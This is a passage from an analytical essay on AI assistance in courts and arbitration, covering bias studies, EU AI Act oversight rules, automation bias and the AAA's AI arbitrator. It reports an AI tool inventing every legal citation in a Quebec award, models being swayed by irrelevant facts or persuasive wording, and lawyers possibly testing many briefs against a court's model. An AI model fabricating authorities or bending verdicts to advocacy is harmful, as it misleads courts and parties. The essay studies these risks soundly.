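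The reduction in variation matters in itself, because a defendant's sentence should not depend on which judge hears the case. The claim about accuracy is harder to accept. Perry and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence and describe the average as a minimal standard. They argue that models which do better by that standard are closer to any plausible correct answer, but this does not follow.

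Suppose that the judges' average is 60 months, that they typically differ from it by 20 months, and that a model always gives 50. The model is only 10 months from the average, so it wins easily. Now suppose that the right sentence is 80 months. The model is off by 30. The judges' typical error combines their spread with the error in their average:

$$\sqrt{20^2 + (80 - 60)^2} \approx 28$$

The judges are now slightly more accurate than the model, although they disagree with one another far more. If the right sentence is 60 months, the model is much more accurate. The test cannot distinguish these two cases because it measures only distance from the average.

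As with panels of judges, averaging does little to reduce a bias that the judges share. A model trained on past judgments could pick up the same bias, and would then score better on this test because of it.

The New York program that imitated judges was also more consistent than they were, but in that case the researchers could check the results against missed hearings, which gave them evidence that removing the variation improved the decisions.

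### Errors that models make

Models can also respond to irrelevant facts. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models on pairs of cases that differed in one detail. The models awarded roughly 1.6 to 3 times as much compensation in a discrimination case when the employer was a prestigious company instead of an ordinary one, compared with 3 times as much for people. DeepSeek V3.1 gave a doctor who stole from patients about a year more in prison than a receptionist who did the same, but the other models that answered showed little difference. The models also rated a student's moral character more highly when someone had broken her iPad, and in most cases the increase was larger than it was for people.

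Liu's study was small, usually with ten answers to each question, and tested models from 2025. They showed less bias than people on some tests and more on others. Their answers could also vary widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

Newer models are not necessarily less biased. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) found that a model's size and release date had no significant effect on how fairly it judged. In Posner and Saran's car-accident study, by contrast, the newest models were the most legally accurate. A model could become very good at finding the right rule and still be too generous to people who sue famous companies.

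The wording of a question can also change the answer. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that it should consider this, it still did not favour the sympathetic defendant, but the precedent no longer had a clear effect. When they asked it to assess the conviction as a legal scholar rather than a judge, the defendant's character began to affect its answer. In other research they cite, some older models gave inconsistent answers to the same legal dispute in up to half of the questions, even on settings meant to remove randomness.

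GPT-5's perfect score suggests that this problem has become smaller. But the experimenters wrote the arguments themselves and had no interest in who won. In a real case, a lawyer with access to the court's model could try fifty versions of a brief on it and file the one that worked best. Lawyers already study judges' habits, but they can't rehearse a case in front of the judge fifty times. A court could make this harder by keeping its model private, but outsiders would then find it harder to test the model.

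Consistency can also spread a single mistake to every case. In the car-accident experiment, GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the state where both people lived. That is correct in South Dakota but wrong in Wyoming, so it scored 100 per cent in South Dakota and zero in Wyoming. If Wyoming's courts had used it, they would have decided every such case wrongly, whereas human judges would have got most of them right. The mistake would at least have been easy to find, and one fix would have corrected it everywhere. Human errors are harder to correct because they differ from judge to judge. A uniform error is most dangerous in areas such as sentencing, where nobody has an answer to check it against.

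### What better models would not settle

Several of these objections apply only to particular models. Models now accept longer inputs, so a trial judgment no longer needs to be summarised, and the newest models in the car-accident study made no legal errors. Further progress could reduce the effects of wording and of irrelevant facts. Anyone who opposes machine judges only because of such failures should be ready to accept them when the failures disappear.

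Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that computers ought not to be given judicial decisions, even though they could make them and some might be correct. His objection was that computers would reach these decisions "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He thought a judge's understanding came from living a human life, which a machine could not share.

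The book was partly a reply to John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". Weizenbaum reports that McCarthy asked, "What do judges know that we cannot tell a computer?", and answered "nothing". McCarthy reviewed the book under the title *An Unreasonable Book* and called it moralistic and incoherent. His question is still a good challenge, because to answer it, defenders of human judges have to name the knowledge that a machine would lack.

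In Posner and Saran's experiments, judges were influenced by things that they left out of their written reasons. Models learn largely from written texts, and Posner and Saran suspect that the models have absorbed an official story in which judges simply apply the law. A computer may therefore lack some of what judges know, because judges have never written it down. McCarthy could reply that judges should write it down, and that a machine is better off without any consideration too embarrassing to put in an opinion. The New York results support him on bail, where the unrecorded influences on judges made their decisions worse.

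Weizenbaum's objection is also weakest for bail decisions. A man who waits two months in jail because a judge misread his risk gains little from knowing that the judge had lived a human life. Sentencing is different because a sentence also expresses blame. Many people believe that only someone who can understand what the offender did, and what prison will mean to him, is in a position to blame him, and greater accuracy would not answer that concern. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, criticise a related hope, that language models can make legal interpretation more objective by supplying evidence of what a text means to ordinary people.

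Posner and Saran suggest letting AI decide some low-stakes disputes that depend on applying rules mechanically, with human judges reviewing the results. They add that people should keep ultimate control because public agreement about which rules to apply mechanically may not last.

Even for bail, someone has to decide how many missed hearings must be prevented to justify keeping one more person in jail, and better predictions can't settle that. New York's judges differed on the number and seldom stated it openly. A program can't recommend anything until someone gives it an explicit figure, which a legislature could debate in public and change.

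## The European Union's rules on human oversight

Under European Union law, a judge should make the final decision, however accurate machines become. Two laws support this. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI tools and the organisations that make and use them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that a machine makes alone.

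### Which court tools are high-risk

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Under point 8(a) of Annex III, these include any tool whose maker intends it to help a judicial authority research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. The reasoning, given in Recital 61, is that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that the final decision must remain a human activity. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (Gültekin-Várkonyi, 2025) notes that the recital is not binding, so the Act's clearest statement about judges is explanatory, and its binding rules are about the tools.

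The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of court software that is and is not high-risk. A program that drafts a judgment from the case file is high-risk, and so is one that suggests which precedents apply to the facts of a case. The Los Angeles court's AI clerk would probably be high-risk too. Speech-to-text software and chatbots that tell the public about deadlines fall outside the category. A program that polishes the style of a finished judgment is exempt because it only improves work that a person has already completed.

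The Commission also leaves out programs that build a chronology from the evidence, provided they don't analyse or evaluate the material. That condition is hard to meet, because a program has to pick out the events that matter to turn 5,000 pages into a timeline. A judge who works from the timeline won't notice a missing event.

The maker of a general chatbot may never have intended it for use by courts. Under Article 25, an organisation that gives such a system a new, high-risk purpose can become subject to the provider's duties. It is unclear whether a judge who pastes a case file into a chatbot has given it such a purpose.

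### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The maker must supply the system in a way that gives the overseer five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column below applies each ability to a judge.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | What it might mean for a judge |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know which kinds of case the program handles badly |
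| (b) Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Remember that a fluent draft can still be wrong |
| (c) Interpret its output correctly | Know that "80 per cent" describes people with similar records |
| (d) Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Discard the draft and write a different judgment |
| (e) Intervene in its operation or stop it | Halt a program that is issuing payment orders in bulk |

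The list has to cover systems that run machines as well as those that produce documents, so not every item matters equally in court. A stop button is useful when a system keeps acting, but it is little help to a judge who already has the finished draft. The power to override is the easiest ability to provide because judges already have it, but knowing when to use it depends on the first three items.

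The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the AI Act's wording on over-reliance, which the Act calls automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that the Act appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and that automation bias is the only psychological bias it names. They found little in the legislative history to explain the choice. The European Parliament had warned, citing experiments, that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgment, but the final recitals omit that passage.

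### What the maker and the court each owe

The Act divides responsibility between the "provider", which builds the tool, and the "deployer", which uses it. Article 14 is addressed to the provider. Article 26(2) requires the deployer, here the court, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

This division of duties does not reflect who controls the causes of automation bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the court controls workload, staffing and much of the training. The provider can put a reminder about over-reliance at the top of every draft, but only the court can reduce the number of drafts a judge has to sign. Yet the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should also have to make overseers aware of it, so far as they control its causes. Their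 reading is sensible, but a court could resist the duty by pointing out that Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias.

A separate duty to train staff has become weaker. Article 4 used to require every organisation that provides or deploys AI to ensure its staff had enough "AI literacy". Since July 2026, these organisations have only had to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. This may be a loss for courts, because practical training in Pakistan changed which tasks judges gave their AI assistant.

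### The date for courts

The high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include uses in the courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

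A system already on the market on 2 December 2027 has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A vendor that installs a drafting tool in one court in November 2027 could therefore go on selling the same tool to other courts, and none of them would have to meet the new duties until August 2030. But AI tools seldom stay the same for that long, so how long this exemption lasts may depend largely on whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change.

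### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Read literally, the article is easy to avoid by having an employee approve every refusal that a computer recommends, because the decisions are then not based solely on automated processing.

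The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the court looked at the whole process of granting a loan. A score can be decisive even when the person using it has full power to decide otherwise.

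In an imaginary court, a housing judge decides whether tenants in arrears can stay if they pay in instalments, and a program scores how likely each tenant is to keep up the payments. The judge's decision matches the score in 96 of 100 cases. As the Dane County trial showed, we can't tell from agreement alone how much a score influences decisions. That depends on how often the judge follows the score when they would otherwise have disagreed with it.

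Suppose that without the score the judge would have reached the same result in 70 of the 100 cases, and that seeing the score never turns agreement into disagreement. In the other 30 cases, the judge kept to their own view in 4 and followed the score in 26, or 87 per cent. That judge is in much the same position as the bank. If the judge would have reached the same result in 94 cases anyway, the score changed the outcome in only 2 of the remaining 6, and it would be odd to say that it made that judge's decisions. A tenant who wants to bring a claim would see the same 96 per cent rate of agreement in both situations.

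If the score counts as the decision, the court needs a legal basis for using it, normally a law with safeguards for the tenant. The tenant also gains a right to meaningful information about the logic behind the score, which Eric Loomis never got from the company that made COMPAS.

The ruling may not apply to judges. A judge hears both sides and gives reasons, and a higher court might accept this as proof that the score was not decisive. The GDPR also largely does not cover criminal courts. Bail and sentencing scores would fall under a separate directive on data in criminal justice, which contains a similar but not identical rule.

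Laux and Ruschemeier also conclude that a court could meet all of the AI Act's oversight duties and still break Article 22. The Act covers how the provider and the court prepare the overseer, while Article 22 concerns what determined the outcome. A well-trained judge who can override the score and is fully aware of automation bias may still follow it every time.

### Human oversight as cover for bad tools

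Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people cannot provide the oversight they require. People are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and telling them to watch for mistakes does not help much. Green also argues that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools and to blame the person overseeing them when something goes wrong.

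The evidence from courts supports part of this, since most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study chose their overrides no better than chance. Article 14 would correctly count those judges as able to override, but it does not require them to use that ability well.

Under the AI Act, a high-risk tool must meet the other requirements even when a human makes the final decision. These include risk management, technical documentation, record-keeping and accuracy. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. A vendor therefore could not skip testing its drafting program because a judge reads every draft.

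The Act's exemptions weaken this reply. Article 6(3) exempts some tools from the high-risk class if they pose no significant risk, and providers assess this themselves before selling the tool, without prior review by an authority. One exemption covers certain tools not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can make a tool influential even when its maker meant it only as support. The exemption therefore depends on human review but removes the rules meant to make that review effective.

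In its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, the Commission interprets the exemptions narrowly for courts. In one of its examples, a program that drafts decisions in small claims qualifies for none of them, because it is too close to the final decision. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* describes the guidelines as the best available indication of how authorities will apply the law, but there is no timetable for adopting them, and only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

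### Assistance can be worse than delegation

A machine that helps a judge may have to meet a lower standard than one that replaces the judge. It is safer only if the judge catches enough of its mistakes to make up for the difference.

Suppose a program gets 10 per cent of payment orders wrong. A ministry approves it because it expects judges to catch 80 per cent of the errors, leaving 2 per cent of orders wrong. But the judges are busy and catch only 20 per cent of the errors, so 8 per cent of orders are wrong. If the ministry had planned to let a program decide alone, it might have required an error rate of 3 per cent and rejected this one. In that case, the human check made the system worse, because the ministry approved a program it would otherwise have rejected. People affected by the orders may also be less likely to complain, since a judge signed each one.

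A human check should therefore count towards a tool's approval only as far as someone has measured how well it works. This does not make delegation the better choice in general, because a program that decides alone also makes errors nobody catches, and governments don't always test such programs properly either.

Another response is to assign each task entirely to either AI or a judge. A court can give AI tasks that don't need a judge, such as removing names from published judgments, and test how well it does them. Where the judge's work and the AI's are hard to separate, as in drafting the reasons for a judgment, the court would have to choose one or the other. That would avoid nominal oversight, but would also give up help that many judges find useful. A court would have less reason to give up that help if it could show that its judges catch the AI's mistakes.

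### Enforcing a duty to be aware

Other countries, including Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa, already require some human involvement in AI-driven decisions, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). The EU's requirements are more detailed, but compliance with them is hard to test by traditional methods. Checking that a judge "remains aware" of something is much harder than measuring how often a program is wrong.

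Laux and Ruschemeier expect some providers to treat the duty as one of notification and put a paragraph about automation bias in the manual. They think this should not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. On their reading, the provider should have to find out whether its measures work, and evidence that overseers relied too much on the tool could count against the provider. There is good reason to prefer this reading, because general warnings achieved little in the experiments on the Loomis cautions.

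Their reading still requires proof that over-reliance occurred. A single mistaken judgment is weak evidence, because a judge who adopts a bad draft may have studied it carefully and agreed with it. Psychologists usually establish a bias from many decisions, under experimental conditions that would be expensive to recreate for a lawsuit. It is also hard to tell which legal decisions were correct, because there is no outside standard to check them against, and an appeal is only another legal procedure.

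For now, Laux and Ruschemeier see expert testimony as the only workable method. An expert could examine the overseer's working conditions and the time stamps on decisions. If a judge opened a thirty-page draft and signed it ninety seconds later, the log alone would be strong evidence that the judge had not reviewed it properly. But the log would not show whether a judge who spent forty minutes on the draft had still deferred to it.

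Enforcement against courts faces two further obstacles. Each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined under the Act, and Article 74 bars the authorities that supervise AI systems from interfering with courts acting in their judicial capacity. Judicial independence justifies that limit, but the limit leaves these authorities poorly placed to investigate how a particular judge used a draft.

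The Act does not mention algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that a provider worried about liability might design its tool to encourage overseers to reject good advice, and that the deployer and the people affected would bear the consequences. They suggest that legislators may have accepted this risk to protect human autonomy. If so, that choice can do serious harm in bail cases, where a judge who wrongly rejects a sound recommendation to release someone sends that person to jail.

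They mainly propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on automation bias. A standard could contain a checklist of known causes and remedies, verified by psychologists, or could require a test of the oversight arrangement. They doubt that legislators would impose such a costly test on every high-risk system. The test need not be very expensive for a court, which could give judges AI drafts in closed cases, with some errors planted in them, and count how many the judges find.

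### Oversight by institutions

Green proposes instead to move the burden from the person using the tool to the agency that wants to adopt it. The agency would have to explain in writing why the tool is suitable and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the case for the tool before the agency was allowed to use it.

Two recent articles apply a similar idea to the courts. In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, Banks (2026) considers judges who review each output and decide whether to follow it, and concludes that overseeing high-risk systems is too big a task for them alone. Banks would still involve judges, but in a different way. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) argues that judges may lack full control over these systems and should not bear sole responsibility for them. It proposes dedicated oversight bodies to deal with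 both the design of the systems and the review of their output.

An institution has a clear advantage over a single judge because it can examine many more cases. Suppose a drafting program leaves out an important defence in 1 case in 50. A judge who uses it for ten cases a month will meet the error about once every five months and, even if they notice it, may think it is an isolated mistake. A body that looked at 5,000 cases would expect to find about 100 such errors, enough to show whether they are concentrated in certain kinds of case, such as those where the defendant has no lawyer. It could then have the program corrected or withdrawn, while an individual judge can normally only stop using it.

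Oversight by an institution can also become a formality. An agency that wants a tool will be tempted to write whatever justification gets it approved, and a panel that meets twice a year may know less about the tool than the judges who use it every day. If the oversight body is part of the government, it might also use its access to monitor how judges decide, which would threaten their independence. Placing the body within the judiciary and limiting it to reviewing the tool's performance would reduce that risk. It still could not read every file, so its review could only add to the judge's own check.

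### English judicial review

In England, claimants might be able to use principles of administrative law that are older than AI. Kazim and Tomlinson describe several that could apply when an official relies too much on a machine, though these uses were still untested in 2023.

Under the rule against fettering a discretion, a person whom the UK Parliament has told to exercise judgment may not simply follow a fixed policy or someone else's instructions. In *Lavender* (1970), which Kazim and Tomlinson cite for this rule, a planning minister refused a company permission to dig for gravel because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because he had in effect let his colleague decide. The same objection applies to an official who lets a risk score decide.

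An official must also take account of relevant considerations and ignore irrelevant ones. An official who looks only at the score may overlook a medical report, and one who uses a score designed for a different type of decision may be relying on something irrelevant. Officials also have a duty of inquiry, which requires them to take reasonable steps to learn the facts they need. An official who accepted a program's summary without opening the file might breach this duty.

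These principles avoid some of the difficulties with Article 14. A claimant whose medical report was ignored can point to the omission without proving that automation bias caused it, so the court doesn't have to examine the official's state of mind. But the claimant has to know about the problem and be able to bring a case, and the remedy comes only after the decision. Judicial review also applies mainly to ministers, officials, and lower courts and tribunals. A High Court judge's ruling has to be challenged by appeal instead.

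A claim is much harder to prove if it rests on a pattern. Kazim and Tomlinson imagine a system that sorts applications by risk, where every case marked high-risk ends in a refusal. The officials may have come to depend on the label, or the high-risk cases may really have been the weakest. To find out, the court would need detailed records of what the program recommended and what the officials did, which public bodies often don't collect or publish. Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to keep logs. Those logs would probably be more useful to an English claimant than a duty on officials to be aware of their own bias.

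## AI arbitration with a human arbitrator's approval

Private arbitration has gone further than most courts in using machines to propose the outcome of a case. An arbitrator is someone the two sides of a dispute authorise to decide it, and courts normally enforce the decision, called an award. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a leading US arbitration provider, launched an "AI arbitrator" that drafts awards for a human arbitrator to review and sign.

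The American Arbitration Association's (AAA) AI arbitrator handles two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the AAA trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards. It runs on OpenAI's models and draws on handbooks in which human arbitrators describe how they evaluate a case, according to Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT*.

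Both sides must agree to use AI arbitration. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), they consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, with a human arbitrator "reviewing, revising as needed, validating, and finalizing" it. The 2025 version of the clause does not include the words "revising as needed". The association promises "100% Human Judgment" on its product page, *AI Arbitrator*, which is hard to reconcile with a clause that has a machine make the preliminary decision.

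### A dispute about a late roof

Suppose a roofing firm finishes a job three weeks late. The building contractor withholds $30,000 because their contract allows a deduction of $10,000 a week for delay. The roofer says another firm's scaffolding blocked the site for two of those weeks, and has a site diary that proves it.

The roofer files the claim online and pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's fees and the arbitrator's pay. The contractor has ten business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, the case goes to ordinary AAA arbitration, provided the two firms had agreed to that. If it accepts, the roofer submits arguments and evidence, the contractor answers and the roofer can reply, with ten business days for each step.

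The system summarises both sides' claims, documents and legal sources, and produces a timeline and a list of key issues. The parties can comment on all of this. If the timeline leaves out the site diary, the roofer can point that out before anyone decides the case. This is a better check than most courts have, because the parties know the documents and have money at stake. In the withdrawn US rulings, the opposing lawyers could object only after the judges had issued the orders.

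The system also picks the human arbitrator from the AAA's roster, though a party can object on grounds such as bias. The arbitrator reads the summaries and the parties' comments, then clicks through a series of screens to confirm or edit each issue. The machine's work could influence the decision at this stage. If the list of issues includes how late the roof was but not who caused the delay, the arbitrator may see the diary as a side issue.

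Next, the system analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can comment on the analysis. Suppose the system wrongly concludes that the scaffolding excuses only one week. An arbitrator who has just read that conclusion may open the diary looking for facts that support it. The most direct anchor is the draft award, which gives the roofer $10,000. An arbitrator who would have awarded $20,000 from the documents alone but moves halfway towards the draft will award $15,000.

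The parties see only the final award, not the analysis or the draft. So the roofer, who would spot the mistake about the scaffolding at once, can't correct it before the arbitrator signs. Afterwards, either side has ten business days to ask for corrections, but only to clerical, typographical or calculation errors.

The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* says that the draft cites the record. The arbitrator can therefore check the pages the draft relies on, but the citations are less help in finding pages it leaves out. The rules require the arbitrator to review the draft and work diligently, but they do not expressly require reading everything the parties submitted. The award is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' comments, and approving a draft takes much less work than rewriting it. Part of the saving comes from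 reading less, since an arbitrator without the system might, as Feiner points out, have to start with hundreds of pages of documents.

The quality of the parties' writing may also matter more than it should. PILA's *Irish Study Finds AI Legal Decision-Makers Can Be "Talked Into" Verdicts* (2026) describes experiments using real appeal cases from Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States. Two AI models argued the opposing sides and a third decided. The researchers changed which models argued to measure how much the quality of the argument affected the result, and it affected every model they tested as a judge. Good advocacy sways human arbitrators too, but here the arbitrator might start from an AI draft already tilted against a roofer who wrote his own statement while the contractor had a lawyer.

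The AAA also offers a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same kind of analysis to predict an outcome from one side's submission. It could help a small firm drop a hopeless claim. If the AAA allows a party to run several versions of the same argument, using the simulator also comes close to rehearsing in front of the judge.

### What the AAA has reported so far

As of March 2026 the AI arbitrator had not issued any awards, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), partly because both parties have to agree to use it. The AAA's product page nevertheless reports "early results" of 20 to 25 per cent faster resolution and savings of at least 35 per cent. Feiner had earlier reported the 35 per cent figure as a projection, so it may not come from finished cases. The AAA also projected that cases would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40 to 50 per cent. But a case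 would last at least nine weeks if both sides used all the time the rules allow.

The product page doesn't give the number of awards or the share of drafts that arbitrators changed. The AAA told Feiner that a human arbitrator is about as likely to disagree with the system as with another human arbitrator. This is reassuring only if the arbitrators reached their own decisions before reading the system's draft, because otherwise anchoring could have produced some of the agreement.

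### Awards that arbitrators allegedly outsourced

Courts have considered two awards whose arbitrators were accused of handing their work to AI. Neither award involved the AAA's system, though an AAA arbitrator issued one of them.

In that case, Mr LaPaglia had lost a claim against the video-game company Valve. SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* reports that the arbitrator issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final briefs, over the winter holidays. LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set it aside, arguing that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role". The award contained claims that neither side had put in evidence, such as that the children's game Roblox was adding horror elements. LaPaglia's lawyers had also asked ChatGPT whether a paragraph looked machine-written, but its answer of yes is very weak evidence.

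The court dismissed the case in December 2025 because the sum at stake was too small for a federal court, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourced His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) reports. The court never decided whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether that would have mattered.

In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitral award in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* because the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, had improperly delegated his authority to AI. Jeanniot had dismissed a clinic's claim for 1.2 million Canadian dollars as filed too late, and every legal source he cited was fictitious. The judge added that minor use of AI would not necessarily invalidate an award. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award over AI-generated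 reasoning.

Jeanniot, however, told *Global Arbitration Review* that he had reached the decision and written the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities, which he did not check. If so, the tool helped justify the decision but did not make it. The court could infer delegation only because the citations were false. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect delegation without such obvious errors. An arbitrator could sign a competent AI draft without reading it, and there would be no fictitious cases to reveal this.

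Someone who suspected this of an AAA award would find it hard to prove. Parties who accept the rules agree not to call the arbitrator or AAA staff to testify. US federal law also lets courts overturn awards only on narrow grounds, such as bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. The law professor David Horton doubts that a fabricated citation would be enough to overturn one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026).

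In California, a losing party could argue that SB 574 forbids arbitrators to delegate a "preliminary decision" to an AI. The AAA could answer that the human arbitrator makes the only decision that counts, and that the parties agreed to the procedure. Horton also thinks a state ban on AI in arbitration might conflict with federal law.

### A brief review looks as fair as a careful one

People tend to see a machine's decision as less fair than the same decision by a human judge. Chief Justice Roberts mentioned this "fairness gap" in his report on AI. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found the gap in two experiments and suggested that features such as a hearing could narrow it. In *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) found that giving people reasons tailored to their case largely closed it.

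Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested the simpler remedy of giving a human the final say. In two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated decisions about bail, criminal sentences and arbitration claims. The decisions came from a person alone, from an algorithm alone, or from a person who had checked what the algorithm proposed. Even minimal human review removed the fairness gap.

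The gap closed completely for white and conservative participants, but only partly for Black liberals. An earlier version of the study, which ACLE (2025) summarises, found that the gap between robot and human courts was smaller among Black participants. Perhaps some of them had less confidence in human judges, in which case adding one would reassure them less.

For everyone else, a brief human review was enough. Chen and colleagues point out that this creates a risk of human-washing, because people may accept a flawed process once a human has signed the result. Participants may have had sensible reasons, such as valuing having a person responsible or assuming that a judge would notice anything seriously wrong. But a provider that wants its process to look fair gains nothing from paying for a longer review.

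If $1,500 of the AAA's fixed $2,500 fee goes to an arbitrator who charges $400 an hour, it pays for less than four hours of work. Cutting the review to one hour would save $1,100 a case, and on these results the public would think the process just as fair. Only someone who measured the errors in the awards would notice the loss of accuracy. Public opinion therefore probably won't protect the parties, though the provider's reputation among lawyers and the arbitrator's conscience still may.

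### When fewer appeals are a loss

Explanations can have a similar effect. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine losing a court case that a judge had decided with AI assistance. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports that, on a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one, while emotional trust was 2.72 without and 3.60 with. Intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 for people who learned how the AI worked, and 4.33 for those who learned how it had reached its recommendation.

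The researchers found that respect was the main reason for the link between explanations and trust. People who got an explanation felt that the court took them seriously, and this accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link. Respect also matters in itself, because being treated impersonally makes losing a case worse.

Whether fewer appeals are a good thing depends on which ones disappear. Suppose 100 people lose their cases, 10 of them because of a mistake. Without an explanation, 50 appeal more or less at random, including 5 of the 10. An explanation that discourages a fifth of appeals, regardless of merit, would spare the courts 9 hopeless appeals, but one person with a good case would give up. If the explanation instead helped people see whether the decision was wrong, all 10 might appeal, along with 20 others. The courts would then hear 30 appeals rather than 40, and could correct twice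 as many mistakes as they could without an explanation.

The Dublin results point towards the less useful kind of explanation. A general account of how an AI works can't reveal an error in someone's own case, but it lowered participants' intention to appeal almost as much as an account of the recommendation itself. But the participants were imagining a case, and people who lose real cases have more reason to look for errors.

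Trust in the process could have another drawback for the roofer, who has almost no right of appeal. Bridget McCormack, who led the AAA until October 2026, told Feiner that parties like feeling heard when the system asks them to check its summaries. They may feel just as satisfied if the arbitrator then ignores their corrections.

### How drafts could freeze the law

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, warned in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (2019) that systems combining human judges with AI could stop the law from changing. Judge-made law shifts gradually through many small decisions, as judges learn new things, retire and are replaced by others with different views. A program changes only when somebody changes it, and inertia, cost and lobbying can hinder that.

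Writing a rule into software also fixes one interpretation of it. Crootof cites an experiment in which programmers automated the enforcement of speed limits. For the same driving, the programs issued an average of about 498 tickets when programmers were told to follow the letter of the law, and 1.5 when they were told to follow its intent. A driver who got a ticket would not see which interpretation the programmer had used.

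Crootof argues that human reviewers may not correct a program that has fallen behind changing social values, because they look for exceptional cases and the program would be wrong in ordinary ones. Judges may also come to see the program's approach as natural, lose the skill of deciding without it, or face criticism whenever they depart from it.

The AAA's system learned from past awards, so the worry applies to it. Suppose arbitrators used to give builders no extra time for heatwaves, but now think that 10 extra days would be right in a typical case. The system, trained on old awards, proposes none. If arbitrators give the draft a weight of 0.4, then

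$$\text{days awarded} = 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times \text{days in the draft}$$

which comes to 6. If the AAA never updates the system, builders will go on getting 6 days. If it retrains the system each year on the previous year's awards, the draft rises to 6 days and the award to 8.4, then to about 9.4 the year after. Regular retraining therefore turns a permanent freeze into a delay of a few years. This assumes that arbitrators keep forming their own views, and Crootof's fear is that they won't.

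Crootof was writing about older systems. The AAA could probably make a language model follow a new rule by adding a paragraph to its instructions, which is faster than waiting for judges to retire. Someone would still have to notice that the rule needed changing, and because arbitration is confidential, outsiders can't easily see whether hundreds of awards are repeating an outdated view. Crootof also accepts that locking in a rule can be deliberate and sensible, as with a constitution. But it matters who makes that choice, because a legislature would bind its successors and a company might favour its own interests.

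### Consent, cost and people who get no decision

The AAA answers several of these objections well by pointing out that nobody has to use the system. Two building firms can reasonably accept a slightly less careful procedure for a $30,000 dispute because it is quick and cheap. They can also agree in advance that the award will be only advisory. McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, thinks criminal cases and citizens' claims against the government should always stay in public courts.

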